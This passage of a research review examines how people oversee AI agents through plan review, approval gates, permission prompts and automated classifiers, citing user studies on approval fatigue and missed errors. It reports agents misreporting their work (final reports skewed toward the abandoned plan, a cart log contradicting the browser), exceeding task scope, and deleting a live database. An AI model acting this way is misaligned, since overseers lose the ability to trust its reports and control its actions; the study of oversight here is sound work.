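Seven of them edited plans, usually to add a personal preference. One found editing easier than writing a plan from scratch. Four thought the agents followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that the agents did not incorporate their changes. Ten tried to change the plan during the run, with mixed success, and one complained that the system "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". An ignored edit may be worse than no edit, because a user who has just corrected a plan has some reason to stop watching the agent.

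Participants wanted to approve payments, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. Several wanted to run tasks in the background, and one said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". The safeguards made three participants more comfortable running tasks in the background, although some participants let errors through.

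Only five of the 12 participants said they would like to use the system frequently. Nobody tried a version without plans, so the study shows what people liked about co-planning but not whether it improved their results.

### Can people spot a bad plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled test with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the agent's initial plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Within each group, some could check and correct each action during the run, while the others let the agent proceed.

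For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted this judgment as accurate if a participant trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted anything less. In each group, 75% to 97% of participants judged accurately on the three tasks that began with a correct plan, but only 3% to 27% did on the three that began with a flawed one. People mostly trusted whatever plan they saw, and letting them edit it did not make their judgments more accurate.

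Editing did help with one flawed plan. The user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Without editing, nobody got a correct result. With editing, 10% of people without control over the run and 13% of those with it got one. Most people missed the flaw, even though the tutorial had explained the one-action rule and the screen had a button for splitting a step.

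Other edits did harm. The plan for the alarm task was already correct, and letting people edit it before the agent ran on its own lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. Across all tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. It also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and made people less confident in the plan. Editing didn't make people better at telling good plans from bad ones, so their lower confidence wasn't limited to the flawed plans, where it might have been useful.

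A task can fail even when the plan is correct. About a third of the tasks with a plan of the highest quality still ended in a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. In the Japan task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error that editing the plan would not have caught. Only 6% of the runs without any user involvement succeeded, compared with 23% when people could check each action.

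GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and current agents would make fewer such mistakes. A greater limit is that the participants had only the same task description as the agent, so they could proofread the plan but had no knowledge of their own to add. Adding information the agent lacks is easier and probably more useful, as when Magentic-UI users added a preference to a plan or when a supervisor knows about a dispute. The result from He and colleagues is a good reason not to count on plan review to catch the agent's errors.

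How much people like a plan is also a poor guide to its quality. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 users answered multi-step questions using plans written by language models. They did about as well with plans they disliked as with plans they preferred. Short plans were popular, but brevity didn't predict which plans helped. The users carried out the plans themselves, so the finding may not fully apply to plans for agents, but it suggests that liking a plan is a weak reason to approve it.

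### Sharing out the steps

In the study by He and colleagues, participants could not return to the plan once the run had begun, so they could not add a step if they then noticed that a transaction was missing. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system without this restriction, a document editor for scientific researchers. An agent proposes a plan, and a switch beside each step assigns that step to the agent or the user. The agent pauses when it reaches a user's step. The user can run a single step, remove irrelevant papers from its result, and then rewrite the steps that follow. If a change makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa drafts new ones.

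Sixteen researchers worked on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. Ease of use did not differ significantly, and neither did the usefulness of the results, which had a median rating of 3.5 for both tools. Participants spent 34% of the session looking over the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat, and they spent more time correcting the output with Cocoa.

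In these short sessions, most people gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. Seven of them then volunteered to use Cocoa for a week, and they kept more steps for themselves, such as deep reading, running experiments and working out a project's central idea. Seven people are too few to establish a pattern, but the change is plausible because people need some experience with an agent before they know which steps to keep.

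The payables supervisor could use the same switch. If she assigns "decide what to tell suppliers in a dispute" to herself at 8:40, she knows the decision is coming. Otherwise the agent may decide for her, or stop at an awkward moment to ask.

### Newer tests with stronger models

For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) first asked ten software practitioners how they review coding agents' plans. Six described skimming, setting themselves a time limit or just passing plans through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to check the code later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Yet Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents.

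Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which requires the agent to list its assumptions in its plan and say whether each one rests on evidence in the code, on an outside source or on nothing. The agent also marks important decisions and the alternatives it rejected, names the sources it could not reach, and attaches checks to each phase of the work. Technical details stay collapsed until someone opens them. The reviewer can comment on any part of the plan or reject a single assumption.

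Sixteen developers used Waypoint to plan one new feature in a bookmark manager and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex to plan another. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
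| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of the agent's run | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Developers made more of the important requests when they could see the assumptions and comment on them. Their requests were also more likely to be carried out, but that can't be attributed to the review screen alone, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to check off each criterion as it works. Developers were more willing to let the agent go ahead with Waypoint, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Their greater willingness could be reasonable if they had checked the right assumptions, or it could be the same misplaced trust that He and colleagues found.

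All 32 results passed the tests for the requested features, as did 16 further runs in which the agent had no plan. So with a clear request and a strong model, plan review wasn't needed to produce software that passed. But the tests covered only part of the work. One run from an ordinary plan passed them all even though the agent had stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile screens. The tests also didn't cover anything developers had added during review, such as a notice showing how many days remain before a deleted bookmark is permanently removed.

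A study of office work came to a similar result. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with an agent that either started at once or first asked questions and proposed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The finished workbooks did not differ notably, but with the plan, people spent less effort refining the result afterwards and liked the tool better. They did part of that work at the start instead, largely by answering the agent's questions. This is useful if the agent would otherwise run for an hour before anyone could object.

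### Does the agent keep to the plan?

Reviewing an agent's plan has little value if the agent then doesn't follow it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents worked with different plans or none. Agents solved more problems with a standard plan, and reminding them of it periodically reduced violations. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Carelessly editing an agent's plan can therefore do more harm than letting it work without one, which is consistent with the damage in the alarm task.

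Sometimes the agent should depart from the plan because it learns things during the run that nobody knew beforehand, but the user then has to find out that it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, recorded actions and final reports from real coding sessions. In general, the reports did not resemble the plan more than the work, but they leaned further towards the plan the more the agent had departed from it. A supervisor who approves the plan and later reads only the report may therefore conclude that everything went as agreed precisely when it didn't. Comparing the plan with the recorded actions is safer, at least for the most important steps.

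### When plan review pays

Whether a review is worth the time depends mostly on how much trouble a flawed run would cause. Suppose a supervisor needs ten minutes to review a plan and finds a serious flaw in one plan out of ten. If a flawed run takes two hours to fix, each review saves 12 minutes on average, barely more than the review takes. If it takes an eight-hour day, each review saves 48 minutes. If the agent only sorts a mailbox and can undo the sorting in a minute, she should let it start without a review.

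The calculation also depends on how often she can find a flaw. The studies fairly consistently suggest that she is likely to improve the plan when the request was ambiguous or when she has preferences or facts that the agent lacks, but unlikely to when she knows no more than the agent and is only checking whether the plan looks sensible. In that case her approval adds little protection, and it does harm if she or her manager treats it as a reason to watch less closely.

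The plan's contents matter too. The 8:40 plan included writing to every supplier whose delivery came up short, a reasonable step that she approved. If the plan had also listed the assumption that yesterday's delivery records were complete, and she had already known about the late bookings, she could have objected and spared four suppliers a mistaken complaint. But no wording of the plan would have prepared her for the email with the new bank account, which arrived six hours later.

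## Which actions should wait for approval, and does approval catch errors?

A plan covers only what somebody foresaw. For everything else, companies use an approval gate, a check that the harness applies to each action before it runs.

### How an approval gate works

The gate classifies the proposed action and then runs it, blocks it or asks a person. The classification should depend on whether anyone can undo the action, how much damage it could do (its stakes), and who or what it affects beyond the task (its reach). The table applies these criteria to the payables agent.

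| Proposed action | Can anyone undo it? | Stakes | Reach | Gate's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | None | None | Run |
| Mark an invoice as matched | Yes, in a minute | Low | The department | Run |
| Complain to a supplier about a short delivery | No | Moderate | Outside the company | Ask |
| Schedule a €14,200 payment | Only until the bank sends it | High | Outside the company | Ask |
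| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not payments already sent | High | Outside the company | Block |

The letter shows why reach needs its own column. It costs almost nothing to send, but once it leaves the company, nobody can recall it.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules in a fixed order. Prohibitions come first and always apply, followed by rules that allow low-risk actions. Any action that neither covers goes to a person.

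The gate should then record the exact action, what the person saw and how they answered. An auditor needs this record. The harness also needs it, because an approval should cover only what the person reviewed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking again if the details change after the review. If the supervisor approves €14,200 for a steel supplier and the agent then changes the account number, the harness should ask her again.

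### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI's action guard is one such gate. Mozannar and colleagues write that the developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The guard requires the user's approval for uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but not for scrolling a page, which never is. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because one button opens a menu and another places an order.

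For a "maybe" action, the guard sends the proposal and the task's history to a language model that acts as a judge. It is instructed to check whether the action could affect anyone's safety or security, be hard to undo, damage data or privacy, or have a real effect on other people. If any of these apply, the user has to approve the action. In the examples included in the instructions, clicking a button that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase needs approval, while typing a harmless search query doesn't. When unsure, the judge should require approval.

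The labels keep the guard fast and predictable, since the model judges an action only when its type doesn't show whether approval is needed. But the model has only the history to go on, so it could recognize that a letter to a supplier leaves the company, but not that the warehouse booked yesterday's goods late. Cautious instructions also lead to unnecessary approval prompts, as some of Magentic-UI's first users said of its shopping-cart prompts.

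### How people answer the prompts

An approval step only works if the person reads the request. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so some of the skimming may be a sensible way to save attention.

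People may overestimate how carefully they review an agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 62% had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Almost half of users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

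*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. These are reports of harm, so they don't show how often such approvals end well.

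### Anthropic's comparison of people with an automated check

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to decide which actions to block. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder skip this check. For most other actions, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

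To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

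Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

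### What the comparison supports

The tester study is strong evidence that people in the middle of other work approve dangerous commands, and a difference of 75 percentage points is far too large to be chance. But 13.6% may be too low for people protecting something of their own. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they could reasonably assume nothing there mattered much. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show how people behave once they have caught one and are on their guard. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts before the planted one may also have been the quickest to click.

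The planted commands were also easy cases for the check. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Users know best what they agreed to, so asking them should help most in these cases.

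The flagged sessions are weaker evidence. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and they may choose manual approval when they work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, so if the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual approval sessions, auto mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the analysis.

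The programmer Simon Willison wrote the day after the announcement that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Given how its testers did, these reviews probably work only if they are rare enough to get the reviewer's full attention.

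### Why other experiments found more careful reviewers

People caught far more in two other experiments from 2026. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asked to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent did several steps earlier. Four groups of 20 each saw a different prompt.

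| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

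Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were so small that the difference from the log could be chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, stating the consequence made no difference, and both groups approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in this group blocked only 53.9% of the seven. Even a filter that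 flags every bad action therefore gives limited protection if the person who makes the final decision often approves what it flags.

Not every action that Yan counted as overreach would bother a user. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. These catch rates therefore don't quite measure how often people would refuse a dangerous command.

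The rates were most likely higher because judging requests was the participants' whole job and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and encountered only one bad command. The payables supervisor's situation is more like the testers', because she has other work and nearly all her prompts are harmless.

### A thousand payments a week

Suppose the payables agent proposes 1,000 payments a week and five are harmful, for instance because the money would go to a fraudster's account. The table shows how many harmful payments a check would stop on average at the rates from these studies.

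| Rate taken from | Share caught | Harmful payments stopped | Harmful payments made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 0.68 | 4.32 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 0.85 | 4.15 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Yan, every action approved by a person | 59.6% | 2.98 | 2.02 |
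| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 75.8% | 3.79 | 1.21 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 |

If each catch is independent of the others, the supervisor has a 48% chance of catching none of the five at a 13.6% catch rate. At an 89% catch rate, at least one still gets through in 44% of weeks.

Human review also blocks some legitimate payments and takes time. At the refusal rates that Hossain and colleagues found, a supervisor would reject 83 of the 995 legitimate payments after reading a short description, and 141 if the consequence was stated. Reviewing all 1,000 payments at 33 seconds each would take more than nine hours. An automated check with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would hold up only four legitimate payments.

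None of these rates come from payments, so they may not transfer. You can often see the danger in the text of a shell command, while a payment to a fraudster can look normal except for the account number. Anthropic built its classifier for code, so a check on payments would need its own information about suppliers and disputes. The supervisor may do better than the testers because she knows the suppliers and has to answer for losses, but she may do worse than the volunteers because only one in 200 of her requests is harmful, compared with one in two of theirs. The five payments may also share a cause, such as a faulty delivery record, so a check might catch all of them or none. A company can find its own rate by putting a few fake bad payments in the queue and blocking the bank from sending them.

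### Prompts that spend attention better

Batching puts several requests on one screen, so the supervisor can see that three payments of €4,000 are going to the same account, which she would miss in separate prompts. However, a button that approves the whole list at once could make her even less careful, so large payments should still be decided individually. There is little evidence on batching, though two of the 12 participants in the study by Mozannar and colleagues preferred to get several questions in one interruption.

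A preview shows what the action would change, such as the old and new account numbers side by side or the list of files that a command would delete. A preview would help with prompts like the one for "python3 setup.py" if the software can work out the effect in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can reverse the action. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that such details help, although people need more time to read them.

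Scoped permission covers a limited set of actions, and expiring permission ends at a set time. The supervisor could combine the two by approving payments of up to €15,000 to one supplier until Friday. Most products instead offer an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) considers this the worst option for long-term security, because each click adds to what the agent may do. Claude Code can limit the scope and duration of network permission for commands that run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an approval opens only the internet addresses listed with the command, and only for that command.

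A sandbox can also replace approval prompts, because the agent may act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Sandboxing works well for code but not for payments, which have to take effect outside the sandbox.

Letting users write their own rules may not help much. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 that got through. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment can't confirm this. Yan recruited extra participants for this group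 alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

A third option besides yes and no lets the user correct the agent, and four of Microsoft's 12 participants asked for one. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. If the supervisor can only refuse a mistaken complaint to one supplier, the agent may propose the same letter to the next. Replying "don't rely on yesterday's delivery records" lets her deal with all four letters at once. But a third option can also reduce oversight. Some prompts in Claude Code offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and turns off most later prompts.

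A fixed prohibition is better than any prompt for actions the agent should never take. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and a user's request can't override the rule. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* also describes softer blocks, which the user can lift by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" isn't specific enough to permit overwriting the code's shared history, but "force-push this branch" is. A ban stated only in conversation is less reliable, because the software shortens long conversations and may drop the message.

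In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules. It therefore makes sense for the company to set the most important prohibitions for everyone. It could start with access to sensitive data, which 61.7% of practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* would never give an agent, and full administrator rights, which 56.1% would never give.

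### Should a person still approve?

Many security managers want people to keep approving the riskiest actions. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions, task-specific permissions and audit trails. ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* describes an emerging practice in which an agent needs a person's cryptographic signature for operations such as financial transfers. The signature gives auditors evidence of who approved the operation. The approver may also know something that no system has recorded.

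Users also can't always control automated checks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer a model's judgement as the only alternative to constant approval requests.

ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, by contrast, argues that people rely too much on a machine's suggestions for such reviews to work, so they should audit the rules and leave individual transactions to the system. A signature doesn't prove that the person read what they approved. In Anthropic's study, 910 of the 1,053 testers would have given their approval.

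This reply is convincing for routine actions but much less so for a few large ones. The worst results come from people who answered many prompts while doing something else. Those results may not apply to a supervisor who sets aside half an hour a day to review the five largest payments, each with a preview. An automated check can handle the rest if it blocks the clearest dangers itself instead of referring every one to her. Auditing the rules is useful too, but it won't reveal a problem that nobody has written a rule for. The law may also require a person for some decisions, regardless of how many errors that person catches.

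### What companies get by default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March as a preview for teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and all users could turn it on by July. It became the default in August, and that default has since spread to enterprise customers. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, current versions start in auto mode on every plan when a person works with Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. This also applies to companies using it through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

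Administrators can turn auto mode off, or keep it on and require the user, instead of the classifier, to approve chosen actions. Requiring the user's approval is a practical way to follow Anthropic's advice about production changes. The classifier also blocks production releases by default, unless the user clearly asks for one. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, manual prompts return until the user approves an action.

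Agents that a company builds with Anthropic's development kit have a different default. If the company sets no mode, the agent starts in manual mode, and the harness refuses every action that needs approval unless the company has supplied a rule allowing it or a way for someone to approve it. A payables agent built this way could not schedule a payment until somebody had decided which payments may run without approval and who approves the rest.

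## Can people tell when an agent has gone wrong?

The payables supervisor has to notice that something is wrong before she can stop or correct the agent. She noticed at 11:30, but only because she happened to know about the warehouse's late bookings.

The person overseeing an agent also has to notice in time that it has gone wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure between agents and people. One of its opening examples is from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database. The founder found out only afterwards. All 12 types occurred both where a person took part in every step and where the agent led the work. But the more an agent did between points of human involvement, the less a person could see, stop or undo.

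### What the interface shows

Magentic-UI has most of the displays found in current products. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the user can watch the agent's browser live. The trace groups the agent's actions by plan step and collapses each group when the step is complete. A progress bar counts completed steps, and a red dot marks any task that needs the user. At the end, the user gets a written answer and can ask follow-up questions. Research agents usually add citations, and coding agents add test results.

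These displays differ in where their content comes from, which affects what a user can miss.

| Display | Where the content comes from | What the user can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live view | The browser or screen itself | Anything that happens while nobody is watching |
| Screenshots | Software that captures the screen at intervals | Anything between two captures or further down the page |
| Step descriptions, summaries and final answer | The agent | Mistakes the agent didn't notice or report |
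| Citations | Sources the agent selected | Better sources the agent never opened |
| Test results | Test software | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| Progress bars and check marks | Often the agent's own judgement | A step the agent wrongly counted as complete |

The agent's own text is the quickest to read but the least independent. If the agent is wrong about what it has done, its summary will contain the same error.

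### What Magentic-UI's users missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such displays. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The first study used the same sessions as Magentic-UI's usability test, in which people ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and priced aquarium passes, so the two papers don't count as separate evidence.

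Users working with the agent got one of nine attempts wrong on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task and ten of 12 on the aquarium task. These counts exclude runs that hit the time limit or a technical fault. The researchers also marked leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent didn't scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which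 affects the price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

Many participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result and checked further only if something seemed odd. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks just like a real one. Others had doubts but did not act on them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

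Current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though by Bainbridge's argument that could make the remaining ones harder to spot.

### Does a shorter trace help?

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's actions as linked boxes. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. Below the requirements, it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

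Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They could open the full trace at any time.

| Summary | Accurate judgements of wrong answers | Accurate judgements of correct answers | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

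Each summary came with its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. But with all three summaries, participants were much better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sensible series of steps can still go wrong in the details, and a flowchart leaves most of them out. Yet participants felt lost without the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

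The specification could also show what the agent had failed to find. A log of actions seldom shows this, because information the agent never found may leave no entry. One participant ranked the specification first for this reason and said the other two summaries sounded confident with little basis.

### A better interface and more misplaced confidence

In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption showed the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

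| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the paper's percentages and average ratings. By these counts, people missed as many errors with the new interface as with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants accepted two correct answers that had been wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace.

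The researchers measured these differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The effect was 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for the time people took to find an error, and 0.85 for their confidence when they missed one. All three estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants. The plausible range for time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so people may not have saved any time. The range for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

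The researchers suspect that the column of check marks made people more confident, but they didn't test a version without it. They had placed the marks by hand according to the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green mark. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and then missed an error elsewhere.

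Some participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the two interfaces. Several participants said they wouldn't check this thoroughly in everyday work, which suggests that people would miss more than 11 of 24 errors outside the study.

### Silent errors in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested which errors people would catch when they were planted in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent error, which the supplied tests did not detect. In the remaining two it had a visible error, which made the tests fail and triggered a comment about the problem. Participants had to get the tests to pass before moving on, and they knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

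One of the silent errors could easily occur in a payables department. The program was supposed to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. A better test is to enter a charge and an equal refund and check that the total is zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. In most of the other cases, they checked but still didn't fix the error. The table shows how far participants got.

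| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without a targeted check. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Many people only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code, without saying what to look for. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realise what it meant. A reminder to check more carefully would therefore probably help less than a hint about what to check.

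People were also confident in work that was wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error (4.30) than when they hadn't (4.12). So a manager can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needs a second look.

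After the first round, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent errors, up from 28%. Their confidence barely changed, and they made extra checks about as often as before, but they targeted those checks better and recognised more of the errors that the checks exposed. The feedback may have helped, although some of the gain could come from practice.

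Two other measures were more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, though part of the difference is the time the repair took. Sixteen people fixed one silent error and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of almost one point higher for the one they fixed, but finding an error could itself make people feel they had been thorough.

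Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. The six beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent errors, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed whether someone was about to miss an error, so software probably can't yet spot a careless reviewer this way.

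The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of those in a task on merging class times. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant said they put in less effort because little was at stake.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

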